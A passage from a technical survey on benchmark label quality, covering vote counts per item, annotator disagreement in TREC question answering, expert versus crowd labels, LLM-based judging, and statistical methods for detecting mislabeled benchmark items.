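| One vote | 1.00 | 80.0% | 0.360 | 0.180 | 0.120 | 0.060 |
| Two votes plus tie-breaker | 2.32 | 89.6% | 0.270 | 0.189 | 0.145 | 0.086 |
| Margin of two | 2.94 | 94.1% | 0.265 | 0.198 | 0.158 | 0.098 |
| Three votes | 3.00 | 89.6% | 0.209 | 0.157 | 0.125 | 0.078 |
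| Three votes, plus two on splits | 3.96 | 94.2% | 0.197 | 0.158 | 0.131 | 0.087 |

If questions are free, one vote per question is best by a wide margin. The margin-of-two rule, which is harder to run, overtakes it once a question costs about 0.7 times as much as a vote. The tie-breaker scheme overtakes it at about 0.8 times, and three votes at about 1.7 times. Three votes at once are never the best choice here. A third vote can't overturn two that agree, so the tie-breaker scheme produces exactly the same labels with 23% fewer votes.

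The break-even point depends on how accurate the workers are. If they are right only 60% of the time, the tie-breaker scheme beats single labels once a question costs a quarter as much as a vote. If they are right 90% of the time, a question has to cost as much as two votes. Dorner and Hardt mention that the scheme might compete with single labels, but they leave its analysis open. In the rough calculation, when questions are free, the scheme is worth at most 90% as much as single labels, and it approaches that figure only when workers do little better than chance.

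A benchmark builder therefore has to compare the cost of a question with the cost of a vote on it. A query from a search log costs almost nothing. Writing a question about a passage requires reading the passage, but so does voting on the answer, so a new question may cost no more than a vote or two. Specialists are expensive whether they write questions or vote on them. A builder may also run out of questions, for example after using every past paper of an examination, and can then spend any remaining money only on more votes.

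Many question-answering tasks are not yes/no, and Dorner and Hardt leave labels with more than two options as an open problem. They suspect that the answer may depend on how the builder combines the votes, since taking the most common answer might extract more information than requiring an absolute majority. For open answers, the rough calculation favours single labels more strongly than for yes/no questions. If no two mistakes ever match, so that a wrong label gives neither system a point, and the builder breaks ties at random, one vote preserves 80% of the gap between two systems and three votes preserve 92.8%. Three votes per question then become the better use of the budget only when a question costs nearly five times as much as a vote. However, builders often collect several open answers to list more of the acceptable wordings, and a majority vote would lose that benefit.

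For sentence selection, where benchmarks use mean reciprocal rank, the calculation also favours more questions. In an example with one answer, system A ranks the answer first and a wrong sentence second, system B reverses the two, and the rest of their lists are identical. Workers recognise 80% of answers and wrongly accept 5% of other sentences, as in the earlier examples. Labels from one worker preserve 75% of the gap in reciprocal rank on average, and a majority vote of three preserves 89%. Squaring these gives 0.56 and 0.79, so tripling the votes yields a gain of 40%. A key in which half of the marked answers are false can thus be adequate for ranking systems if the false answers are unrelated to what the systems return.

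By the same reasoning, a yes/no label from an expert who is always right is worth 1/0.36, or about 2.8, single votes from workers who are right 80% of the time. An expert who charges ten times as much per label is therefore poor value for comparing systems, unless the workers tend to make the same mistakes as one of the systems.

The organisers of a TREC evaluation faced a related choice in 2024, when they tested systems that retrieve documents and write an answer with citations. Each answer sentence could cite up to 20 passages, typically 500 to 1,000 characters long, and an assessor had to read each passage to judge whether it supported the sentence. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) reports that the budget did not cover every passage. The organisers had assessors judge only the first passage each sentence cited, so that they could cover more topics. The comparison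 is fair only if all systems cite their best evidence first.

### Scoring against each annotator

Dorner and Hardt treat a minority vote as a mistake. They define the correct label as the one that most workers in the whole pool would give. Resnick and colleagues consider what a benchmark builder should do when the minority view may be valid. They separate tasks with an objective truth, such as whether a patient has a tumour, from tasks with a subjective truth, such as whether a joke is funny. For subjective tasks, they define a system's quality as its expected agreement with a randomly chosen person. A builder should then score the system against each annotator separately and average the scores.

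Their simplest example is an item on which 60% of people say yes. A system that answers yes agrees with 60% of people, so its score should be 0.6. Its average score is instead 0.648 against the majority vote of three people and 0.683 against the majority vote of five. As the panel grows, the score approaches 1, which is what the system would get if everybody agreed.

The same effect can put two systems in the wrong order. Suppose that 90% of people say yes to 35% of the items, and 30% say yes to the other 65%. One system always says yes and another always says no. Scored against one person's answer per item, the first system gets 51% and the second 49%. Scored against the majority vote of three people, the first gets 48.1% and the second 51.9%, and larger panels widen the difference. The first system leads against single answers partly because it gets credit for matching the 30% who say yes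 to most of the items, and majority voting reduces that credit.

Whether this is a reversal depends on whether those 30% are mistaken. If they hold a legitimate view, the system that always says yes is better and the panels are wrong. If they are mistaken, the correct answer to 65% of the items is no, so the system that always says no is far better and the single votes are wrong. The second case also violates Dorner and Hardt's assumption about label accuracy, because votes are right 70% of the time on items that only the better system gets right and 90% of the time on items that only the worse system gets right. Collecting more single votes would then increase confidence in the wrong ranking. A benchmark builder therefore has to decide whether dissenting votes are legitimate views or mistakes before deciding how many votes to buy.

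When workers are right 80% of the time and two systems are close, averaging the scores against three annotators detects the difference almost exactly as well as scoring against their majority vote (0.63 on the scale above, before dividing by cost). Averaging does better with less accurate workers and slightly worse with more accurate ones. Resnick and colleagues point out that if annotators click the wrong button, their recorded answers no longer reflect their views, and averaging does not correct for this.

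They also recommend scoring against individual annotators, even when the truth is objective, if a mistake on an obvious item is worse than one on a borderline item. This penalises a system more for getting obvious items wrong. If all mistakes count equally and the true answers are available, the builder should use those answers.

The unsettled case is the one where the truth is objective, all mistakes count equally and nobody has the true answers. Resnick and colleagues show that no panel size guarantees the right ranking for every pair of systems. In their example from the previous section, panels of three put system D ahead of the more accurate system C, whereas single annotators put C ahead by 0.08 points. Extending their calculation shows that panels of five also put D ahead, by about 0.08 points, and that panels of seven or more put C ahead again. Their other example uses a different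 score and produces a reversal only within a very narrow range of system accuracies. Both examples involve tiny measured differences, so they prove that reversals can happen but not that they are common.

Resnick and colleagues consider this case rare, because an objective truth usually becomes known eventually. Factual question answering seems to fit the case more often than they suggest. A question about who won an award has a true answer, but the benchmark's builder usually has only the annotators' answers, and accuracy weights every question equally. Someone could look up most of these answers carefully, but that costs more. Resnick and colleagues recommend obtaining the truth for at least a sample of items, which would also show whether the workers' errors favour one system.

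Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*, suggest changing the task by asking workers to compare two items, for example to say which is more toxic. In their simulations of subjective labelling, a majority vote magnified biases that the workers shared. Combining pairwise comparisons with the Elo system used to rate chess players magnified these biases less and usually gave more accurate labels.

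### Evidence from simulated budgets

Several groups have tested the trade-off by simulation, mostly on judgments of toxicity or safety. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) fitted probability models to five sets of human labels. They drew the gold answers and system A's answers from the same model, and system B's answers from a distorted version of it, so A was better by construction. With a fixed total of 2,500 ratings on the toxicity data, A had the higher accuracy in 86% of runs when each item had one rating. This fell to 70% with five ratings on each of 500 items, and to 41% with 100 ratings on each of 25, probably because the systems often tied on so few items.

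The best number of ratings per item rose with the number of possible answers. In a simulation with 1,000 ratings in total, where one answer was more common than the others, the best number for measuring accuracy was one with two options, four with four options, ten with five options and 80 with twelve. This fits Dorner and Hardt's suspicion about questions with many options. But it is weak evidence for question answering, because the simulated systems also answered each item that many times and submitted their most common answer. More ratings therefore changed the systems as well as the gold labels, whereas Dorner and Hardt's systems stay fixed.

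Pandita and colleagues conclude that more ratings per item are often more useful than more items. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, write that one to five raters are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. Both conclusions apply when the goal is to capture the whole spread of human answers. For accuracy against the majority answer, Korn and Welty recommend more items. They estimate that about 1,000 ratings are often enough if the builder divides them between items and raters to suit the score.

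These simulations treat the ratings on different items as unrelated, but on real platforms the same person rates many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) resampled real ratings in a way that accounts for this. On the toxicity data, where the same people had rated a batch of 20 comments, the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. One rating per comment was still best for accuracy. On data about chatbot safety and offensive language, however, 40 to 100 ratings per item were best for accuracy, contrary to the single-label rule. Here too, each simulated system's answer was a vote among as many people as rated the item, which may explain part of the difference.

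For scores on a numerical scale, the balance also shifts towards more ratings. Pandita and colleagues report that *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2026) found on seven datasets that extra ratings per item often mattered more than extra items when systems predicted numbers.

The number of different judges matters separately from the number of votes per item. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) studies a method that estimates each judge's reliability while ranking language models from pairwise comparisons. Adding judges steadily improved the ranking when there were many comparisons in total, but could make it worse when there were few, because the method then had too little data on each judge.

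*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measures how quickly extra votes lose their value. It tests how well the votes already collected predict another annotator's label, using three collections of conversations labeled for emotion. The second additional vote improved the predictions only 32% to 38% as much as the first. In a simulation with 15 budgets, spreading the votes over more items beat concentrating them on fewer in every case, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. The paper does not present this as a rule for every project, and its simulation measured predictions of annotators' labels, not rankings of systems.

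## Do rankings survive when assessors disagree?

Disagreement among annotators should leave a ranking mostly intact if it doesn't depend on which system gave the answer and the systems' scores are far apart. NIST tested this on real systems in 1999, in the TREC-8 question-answering track.

### Three assessors for every answer

In *Building a Question Answering Test Collection*, Voorhees and Tice (2000) had three assessors independently judge every answer string for the 198 scored questions. The answers came from runs submitted by the participating groups, where a run is one system's answers to all the questions. An adjudicator then compared the three sets of judgments, keeping the majority's view when the assessors' opinions differed. The adjudicator could overrule the majority if assessors had misapplied the guidelines.

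The assessors disagreed even about answers to simple questions. When the question was when French revolutionaries stormed the Bastille, some assessors accepted "July 14", others accepted "1789", and everyone accepted "July 14, 1789". When the question was where the Taj Mahal is, they disagreed about whether to accept Atlantic City, New Jersey, which had a casino of that name.

The assessors differed on only 6% of the strings, but most strings were plainly wrong and nobody disputed those. A stricter measure is overlap, the number of strings that all the assessors accepted divided by the number that at least one accepted. It averaged 0.64, so on average more than a third of the strings that one assessor accepted were rejected by another. Assessors agree even less about whole documents. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe et al., 2025) lists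 overlaps between 0.30 and 0.49 for three older studies of whether a document is relevant to a search topic.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from inconsistent judging rather than differences of opinion. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011), in *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, looked for pairs of nearly identical documents that TREC assessors had judged for the same topic. Among pairs with at least one document marked relevant, the two judgments conflicted 15% to 24% of the time, depending on the collection. In the TREC-6 collection, conflicting pairs were on average 133 documents apart in the judging order and consistent pairs were 32 apart, so the assessors' standards seem to have drifted as they worked.

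To measure the effect on the ranking, Voorhees and Tice ranked 41 runs by mean reciprocal rank, first with the adjudicated labels and then with several alternative answer keys. They built many single-assessor keys by taking each question's labels from one of its three assessors, using a different combination each time. The last column of the table converts tau into the approximate number of pairs of runs that changed order.

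| Answer key | Kendall's tau with the adjudicated ranking | Swapped pairs, out of 820 |
|---|---|---|
| One assessor per question, average | 0.956 | 18 |
| One assessor per question, lowest | 0.915 | 35 |
| One assessor per question, highest | 0.988 | 5 |
| Majority of the three | 0.968 | 13 |
| Accepted by any assessor | 0.978 | 9 |
| Accepted by all three | 0.915 | 35 |

Majority voting came no closer to the adjudicated ranking than accepting every string that at least one assessor accepted, although the difference of four pairs is too small to mean much. Requiring all three assessors to agree produced the ranking furthest from the adjudicated one, which fits the earlier calculation that unanimity rejects many correct answers.

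Disagreement among assessors changed the runs' scores more than their ranking. An assessor who rejects "1789" as the date of the storming of the Bastille rejects it for every run that returned only the year, so the scores of many runs fall together. Counting an answer as correct if any of the three assessors accepts it can only raise a run's score, and requiring all three to accept it can only lower the score.

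The ranking was also protected because the assessors judged the strings after the systems had run, so no system could have learned the assessors' habits. Such learning is the main way label errors come to favor one system. The disagreements also differed from question to question, so they could average out over the 198 questions.

The runs also varied widely in quality. Disputes about dates cannot put a run that answers a tenth of the questions ahead of one that answers two-thirds of them. In a rough model, the 41 scores are evenly spaced, and a change of assessors shifts the difference between any two runs by a random amount. To swap 18 pairs on average, that shift must typically be about 1.7 times the gap between neighbouring scores. If the 41 scores spanned only a fifth of the range, the same shifts would swap about 112 pairs, and tau would be 0.73 instead of 0.956. The TREC-8 result therefore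 applies to a field of mixed quality and is weak evidence about the order of the five best systems on a mature benchmark.

The correlations would also be slightly lower with new assessors, because the single assessors' judgments went into the adjudicated key. The practical conclusion was still that one assessor is enough to rank the systems. TREC slides describe one judge's labels as equivalent to the "expensive adjudicated" ones if there are enough questions. Dorner and Hardt proved a theorem in favor of single labels more than twenty years later.

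### Patterns in place of assessors

NIST also wanted researchers to be able to score new systems without hiring assessors. This is fairly easy in document retrieval, because a label is attached to a document number and applies to any later system that returns that document. But a new question-answering system returns new strings that nobody has judged. NIST therefore wrote answer patterns, which are regular expressions (formulas that describe a set of strings) meant to match the correct answers to each question.

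When Voorhees and Tice scored the TREC-8 runs with the patterns, tau with the adjudicated ranking was 0.96, about the same as for a single assessor. But the patterns misjudged whole classes of answers. A pattern that lacks some phrasing of an answer rejects that phrasing every time, and one that accepts the right words in the wrong context also does so every time. These errors affect the systems that favor a particular kind of answer, whereas an assessor's errors are scattered over all the runs. So two keys can have the same tau on these 41 runs and still differ in how reliably they would rank a new one.

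A team at the MITRE Corporation scored the same runs with a looser program that counted an answer as correct if it contained enough of the content words in a human-written answer key. According to *How to Evaluate your Question Answering System Every Day*, the program agreed with the human judgments 93% to 95% of the time, but tau was only 0.920. That is about 33 swapped pairs, compared with 18 for a single assessor.

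The patterns did worse in later years. Lin (2005), in *Evaluation of Resources for Question Answering Evaluation*, tested them on the runs from TREC 2002 and 2003, where assessors accepted an answer only if its cited document supported it. Lin's lenient score checked only whether the string matched the pattern. The strict score also required the cited document to be on NIST's list of documents known to contain the answer. Tau with the official ranking was between 0.81 and 0.88. For 2002, the strict score reversed the order of 192 of the 2,211 pairs of runs. In 38 of those pairs, the official scores differed by more than 0.05, the gap Voorhees had found necessary for a confident comparison.

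One of Lin's examples shows how a pattern accepts a response that an assessor would reject. For the question "Who was the first black heavyweight champion?", a run returned the correct answer, "Jack Johnson", with a document that describes Joe Louis as the first African-American heavyweight since Johnson to get close to the crown. The name matches the pattern, but the document doesn't say that Johnson was the first black champion.

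The patterns and document lists were nearly useless for scoring systems that had not taken part in the evaluation. A person extracted correct answers to the first 100 questions of 2002 from the document collection. These should have scored 1.0 apart from differences of opinion, but their strict score was 0.53. Lin then removed everything one group's runs had contributed to the document lists and scored those runs as if they were new. The best run of 2003 fell from 0.649 to 0.446, which would have put it seventh. Assessor disagreement had never caused an error this large. The lists favored the systems that had helped build them, because they averaged about four documents per question, all found by participating systems.

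### A retrieval benchmark judged again

The TREC-8 assessors could not have influenced the systems, but researchers use a published benchmark for years, choosing designs by their scores and training new models to imitate those that scored well. Parry and colleagues suspected that systems could absorb the original assessors' opinions this way, and tested this on the passage collection of the TREC 2019 Deep Learning track.

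The collection has 43 queries from Bing's logs, such as "is cdg airport in main paris". A NIST assessor had graded passages for each query on a scale from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). For the new study, eight academics who work on retrieval served as assessors, two per query. They judged all passages with an original grade of at least 1, and each also judged a sample of 100 passages with grade 0. They knew that someone had judged the passages before, but they didn't see the grades.

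The annotators' grades differed a great deal from the originals. Cohen's kappa with the original assessor was between 0.11 and 0.19 on the four grades, and about 0.3 when the grades were reduced to yes or no. The queries don't describe what the searcher wants, so each annotator has to imagine it. For the query about types of dysarthria (a speech disorder) in cerebral palsy, one annotator imagined a patient's sibling who wants to know what to expect. The other imagined a medical reader who already knows the conditions and needs only the connection between them, and graded almost every passage as not relevant.

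The ranking of the systems was still fairly stable. The score was nDCG@10, which adds up credit for the first ten passages a system returns, with more credit for higher grades and higher positions, and divides the total by the best possible one. Kendall's tau with the original ranking averaged 0.879 when the relevance judgments came only from the new annotators, and 0.897 when they came from a mix of the new annotators and the original assessor. Voorhees had found 0.890 for older document collections.

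The exceptions were mostly near the top of the ranking. Parry and colleagues drew 10,000 random mixtures of the annotators' grades and counted how often each pair of systems changed places. Pairs that swapped often despite a large score difference tended to include one system built on a large language model and one older kind of neural system. Runs in which GPT-4o reordered keyword search results dropped significantly in rank on the new labels. Its position was more stable when it reordered the results of a neural search system.

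These results are consistent with overfitting to the original assessors but don't establish it. RankZephyr, a smaller model trained to imitate a large language model's rankings, often moved up on the new labels, although overfitting should have moved it down. Parry and colleagues instead attribute GPT-4o's drop to such models' sensitivity to the order in which they receive the passages.

Parry and colleagues also treated the new annotators as a search system. They ranked the passages by the average of the new grades and scored this ranking against the original grades. It reached an nDCG@10 of 0.81, while the best systems reach 0.78 to 0.80. A system that scores above 0.81 may therefore be matching one assessor's reading of the queries better than other careful people do, and Parry and colleagues advise caution with any further gains on this collection.

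How much of this applies to question answering depends on the task. Answer sentence selection is very similar, since it also scores ranked lists of short texts for queries from search logs. Any benchmark with a fixed answer key can be reused for too long. But relevance grades are more a matter of opinion than a film's release year, so annotators should agree more on short factual answers, as they did in TREC-8. The stability of rankings may not carry over either, because changing one label can halve a question's reciprocal rank, while changing one grade has a limited effect on a query's nDCG@10, which depends on ten passages.

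### Experts and crowd workers

Groups of annotators can also disagree because their standards differ. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, studied this with MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons between two language model replies. Two crowd workers and two experts chose the better reply in each comparison. The two experts disagreed on half of the comparisons, so any majority within a group depends heavily on how ties are broken. Jha therefore used the 2,885 comparisons on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts.

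Even on these easier items, the crowd and the experts gave different labels 23.6% of the time, counting "equally good" as a label, and picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. But the six models ranked in the same order with either group's labels. The rankings also matched on MT-Bench, another set of comparisons with six models, although its authors and recruited experts gave different labels on 30.5% of 246 items.

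Most of the differences cancelled out, but switching from expert to crowd labels still changed each model's win rate by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Two models swap places when their changes differ by more than the gap between them, and Jha puts the standard deviation of that difference at 2.6 points. Jha then spreads more models evenly over the same range of win rates and calculates the chance that at least one pair of neighbours swaps.

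The last two columns below apply the same model to every pair, not only to neighbours.

| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance of at least one swap | Average number of swapped pairs | Average tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 0.28 | 0.3 of 15 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 0.86 | 2.1 of 45 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 0.9997 | 13.4 of 190 | 0.86 |

With 20 models, at least two are practically certain to swap places, although most of the order stays the same. The third column is the one to use for comparing neighbouring models, while the last is reliable for sorting strong models from weak ones.

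The calculation assumes that the changes are normally distributed and independent from model to model, and that their size, measured on six models, is the same for others. It also assumes that the models' scores are evenly spaced. Jha argues that the calculated chances are too low because real leaderboards are more crowded in places.

To support the extrapolation, Jha repeatedly redrew the comparisons at random and recomputed both rankings. At least one model changed places in 28% of the draws. The match with the 0.28 in the table looks like a coincidence, because the table assumes six models 4.0 points apart, whereas the real gaps were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. Jha gives the two models separated by 0.8 points a 38% chance of swapping, so the chance of a swap somewhere among the six must be at least that high. Applied to the real gaps, the statistical model behind the table gives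 about 60%. The random draws instead measure how much the rankings depend on which comparisons are in the dataset. The figures for ten and twenty models therefore rest on the assumptions alone, though the general point that crowded leaderboards are less stable does not depend on the exact numbers.

Preferences between replies also differ from factual answers because there may be no correct choice. Experts and crowd workers would presumably agree more often on a factual question, such as who won an award. But the leading systems on a question-answering benchmark are often less than a point apart, so even a few disagreements could change their order.

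### Judging the answers instead of matching a key

In all the comparisons so far, people judged the systems' outputs or the passages they returned. Many short-answer benchmarks instead score each output by matching it against a fixed list of answers. When people have judged the same outputs, the ranking of systems has sometimes changed much more than it did from one assessor to another.

The 2020 EfficientQA competition used questions from Natural Questions with up to five reference answers each. Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition*, had three raters judge the best systems' answers. An answer counted as definitely correct if at least two raters said so.

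| System | Exact match | Definitely correct, according to raters |
|---|---|---|
| MS UnitedQA | 54.0% | 65.8% |
| FB Hybrid | 53.9% | 67.4% |
| FB system | 53.3% | 65.2% |
| Ousia-Tohoku Soseki | 50.2% | 62.0% |
| BUT R2-D2 | 47.3% | 59.0% |
| UCLNLP-FB system | 33.4% | 39.4% |
| NAVER RDR | 32.1% | 42.2% |
| UCLNLP-FB system (29M) | 26.8% | 32.5% |

Every system scored higher when people judged its answers than on exact match, and two of the 28 pairs of systems swapped order, for a Kendall's tau of 0.86. One swap was between the top two systems, which had been 0.1 points apart. The other changed the winner among systems smaller than 500 megabytes, where UCLNLP-FB led NAVER RDR by 1.4 points on exact match but trailed by 2.8 points when people judged. UCLNLP-FB found the most similar question in a stored collection, which included the Natural Questions data, and returned its answer. This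 may have given its answers the same form as the reference answers, whereas NAVER RDR extracted its answers from Wikipedia passages.

Ambiguous questions were not the main cause of the instability. Min and colleagues also ranked the systems on the 51.5% of questions that passed a test for being unambiguous. They report that the order by human judgment stayed the same, but their figures show one swap, with the FB system overtaking MS UnitedQA by less than a point.

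Rankings change much more when they include language models that write their own sentences. Kamalloo and colleagues took 301 questions from NQ-Open and collected 1,490 distinct answers from 12 systems. Two of the researchers judged each answer without knowing which system had given it or whether it was in the answer key. They disagreed on 13.6% of the answers, and a third person settled those. The tau between the exact-match ranking and the human ranking was only 0.23.

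InstructGPT, a language model from OpenAI, caused most of the change in ranking. Without examples in its prompt, it scored 12.6% by exact match, the lowest of all, and 71.4% by human judgment. With 64 example questions and answers, it scored 33.9% by exact match and 75.8% by human judgment, the highest of all. The examples raised its exact-match score by 21 points and its human-judged accuracy by only 4, so they mostly taught the model the form of the expected answers. Without the two InstructGPT entries, tau for the other ten systems is about 0.65. That is still low, but those ten all scored between 46% and 53% by exact match.

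Half of the correct answers that exact match had rejected were the gold answer in different words. Another 21% answered questions that ask for a list or have many possible answers, and 15% were more or less specific than the gold answer, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960".

Pattern matching handled such variation better. On 444 questions from TREC 2002, whose answer keys are regular expressions, scoring with the patterns ranked the modern systems in the same order as human judgment did, except for the two InstructGPT entries. But the best system of 2002 ranked ahead of both entries under the patterns and behind them under human judgment. As with the TREC-8 patterns, the ranking was reliable only for systems similar to those the key was made for.

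Whether rankings change also depends on the benchmark. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) compares answer-key matching with human judgment on five systems, including GPT-4 and BingChat. On Natural Questions, three of the ten pairs of systems swapped order when people judged the answers, and GPT-4 replaced BingChat in first place. On TriviaQA, the order was the same with both methods. One likely reason is that the TriviaQA key lists many alternative names for each answer.

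Rankings also depend on the reference when answers are longer. In *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (2025), people judged 28 systems' answers to 100 patients' questions about their hospital stays. Automatic scores for similarity to a clinician's answer ranked the systems much as people did when judging whether the response answered the question. The correlation with human rankings changed substantially when the reference was instead the relevant sentences from the patient's notes.

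Many evaluations now use a language model to decide whether an answer agrees with the key. This can preserve the ranking well when the models' scores are far enough apart. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), three graduate students judged the responses of four frontier models, and their judgments produced the same ranking as GPT-5.6-Sol's. GPT-5.6-Sol scored every model between 0.9 and 2.0 points higher than the students did. It was one of the four models, and its own score increased the most, but the nearest model was 1.5 points below it and also got an increase.

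A meta-analysis in *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) found that researchers rarely check automatic judges against people. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) reports one such check, on span extraction. Scores based on exact match or word overlap had a correlation of at most 0.45 with human judgments, while each of three language models used as judges had a correlation of at least 0.65.

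*ECUAS$_n$* (2026), a paper about systems that report how confident they are in each answer, reports that errors in automatic labels greatly affect the ranking of the systems. Its experiments combine four language models with three ways of obtaining a confidence score. The usual automatic labels for TriviaQA, which compare each answer's meaning with the key, were often wrong, so the researchers judged the answers to 455 questions by hand.

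It would be surprising if label errors changed a ranking based only on accuracy, because the four models' error rates range from about 6% to 25%. But the three confidence methods for one model produce nearly the same answers. They differ mainly in whether they assign low confidence to the wrong ones, and a good model gives few wrong answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave about 29 on 455 questions. If an automatic judge also rejected 15 of its correct answers, a third of the answers labeled as wrong would actually be right, and a method would lose points for correctly reporting high confidence in them. So as systems improve, the same number of label errors has a larger effect on any comparison that depends on the systems' wrong answers.

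## How are wrong labels in a published benchmark found and judged again?

Parry and colleagues could reassess every relevant passage in their collection because it had only 43 queries. Most benchmarks are too large for that. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice examinations, has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, and reviewers would have to know each subject. People who repair a benchmark therefore usually flag the items whose labels look doubtful, judge those items again, and correct the label, drop the item or leave it unchanged.

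Re-judging only flagged items saves money and overturns fewer correct labels. Suppose 300 of 10,000 yes/no labels are wrong, and three reviewers, each right 90% of the time, vote on every item. Their majority is right 97.2% of the time, so it corrects 292 wrong labels but overturns 272 right ones, leaving 280 errors. If they vote on only 400 flagged items, half of them mislabeled, they correct 194 labels and overturn about 6 right ones. About 111 errors remain, 100 of them on items that nobody flagged.

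### Confident learning

The best-known audit, published by Northcutt and colleagues in 2021, covered ten test sets of images, text and sound. They flagged items with confident learning, a method from *Confident Learning* (2019) that compares each label with the predictions of a trained classifier. A classifier may have memorised the labels it trained on, so they split the data into parts and predicted the labels in each part with a classifier trained on the others.

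The method then sets a threshold for each label, equal to the average probability that the classifier gives that label on the items that carry it. If an item labeled "yes" reaches the threshold for "no", it counts as a probable "no". An item that reaches several thresholds counts towards the most probable label. Here is an invented example with 1,000 candidate sentences, where the thresholds are 0.70 for "yes" and 0.95 for "no":

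| Given label | Probably "yes" | Probably "no" | Reaches neither threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (50 sentences) | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| No (950 sentences) | 6 | 600 | 344 |

The method scales the first two counts in each row up to the size of the row. Of the 50 sentences labeled "yes", an estimated 12.5 are really "no", and of the 950 labeled "no", an estimated 9.4 are really "yes". Dividing all the scaled counts by 1,000 gives the estimated joint distribution of the given label ỹ and the true label *y\**. The share of wrong labels is whatever lies off its diagonal:

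$$\rho = 1 - \sum_i \hat{p}(\tilde{y}=i,\, y^*=i)$$

This is about 2.2% in the example, so the method flags the 22 sentences with the lowest margins. The margin is the classifier's probability for the given label minus its highest probability for any other label. If a sentence is labeled "yes" but the classifier gives "yes" a probability of only 3%, its margin is 0.03 − 0.97 = −0.94.

The estimate assumes that the chance of a labeling error depends only on the true label. Northcutt and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that people are more likely to mistake a tiger for a cheetah than for a CD player. It does not hold for individual items that mislead most annotators, such as the question about the 1975 Oscar.

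For each flagged item, five crowd workers chose the given label, the classifier's label, both, or neither. The item counted as an error unless at least three of them chose the given label. On average, 51% of the flagged items counted as errors, ranging from 15% for MNIST's handwritten digits to 90% for AudioSet's sound clips. The 3.3% error estimate is based on these confirmed items.

Northcutt and colleagues used a loose rule for counting errors, because a flagged item also counted as an error when the workers could not agree on an answer. On IMDB, a set of film reviews labeled positive or negative, 725 of the 1,310 flagged reviews counted as errors, but most workers chose the opposite label for only 173 of them. On ImageNet, 2,916 of 5,440 flagged images counted as errors. They corrected the 1,428 on which most workers preferred the classifier's label, and left the other 1,488 out of their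 comparison of models.

Small networks outranked large ones on those corrected images, as described earlier. The pattern also appeared on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. With corrected labels, the network VGG-11 overtakes the larger VGG-19 if the share of mislabeled images rises by five percentage points.

### Patterns in the systems' answers

Confident learning needs a classifier trained for the task and a fixed set of labels. Many question-answering benchmarks have neither, but they have graded answers from dozens of systems. If strong systems fail a question and weak ones pass it, the answer key may be wrong.

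Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, derive this test from the common practice of summarising a system by its average score. If that average captures everything the results reveal about a system's ability θ, the probability that the system answers question *j* correctly must follow the Rasch model,

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta - z_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

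where *z<sub>j</sub>* is the difficulty of the question. A stronger system is then more likely to be right on every question, so results on any two questions should be positively correlated across systems. Truong and colleagues look for questions that break this rule, using three statistics. One is the average correlation between a question and all the others, another compares those associations with what chance would produce, and the third is the correlation between success on the question and the total score.

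Earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 questions in GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, as invalid. All three statistics found these questions faster than simpler measures did, but none found them all. Experts then reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of the 50 were flawed. In GSM8K, the reviewer also found 16 invalid questions that the earlier reviewers had missed.

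Some of these flaws had causes other than a wrong answer key. For one GSM8K question whose answer is seven dollars, the scoring program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". In a Thai examination, a text-recognition program had probably misread the numeral seven as a three, so none of the printed options was correct.

The method assumes that the benchmark measures one ability, so a sound question that needs a different skill from the rest can also have negative correlations. Truong and colleagues found that precision rose with the number and variety of models, and they recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

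Land and Bikel applied a more flexible model to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, some testing factual knowledge or mathematics and others asking which of several replies is better. They used the answers of 114 language models and item response theory, a family of methods for analysing examinations. Their formula has four parameters per item:

$$P(\text{correct}) = c + (d-c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big)$$

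Here *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is how sharply it separates weak from strong models. The floor *c* is the success rate of very weak models, which may guess, and the ceiling *d* is the success rate of arbitrarily strong ones. For a sound item, *d* should be close to 1.

Land and Bikel fit each item twice, once with *d* fixed at 1 and once at 0, and flag it if the second fit explains the answers better. For an item with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, if *c* is 0.25 and *d* is 1, a weak model (θ = −1) matches the key 34% of the time and a strong one (θ = 1) 91% of the time. If *c* is 0.9 and *d* is 0, the weak model matches it 79% of the time and the strong one 11%. To keep mislabeled items from distorting the ability scale, Land and Bikel first estimate each model's θ from items on which the results agree with the overall order of the models.

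The test flagged 874 items. To check them, Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4, a language model, weigh the judgments of several strong models and mark each label as correct, wrong or subjective. It marked 81% of the flagged items as wrong or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. Among the 200 most suspicious items, leaving out the subjective ones, 95% were mislabeled. A much simpler method, counting how many of the ten best models disagree with the answer key, reached 91.5%.

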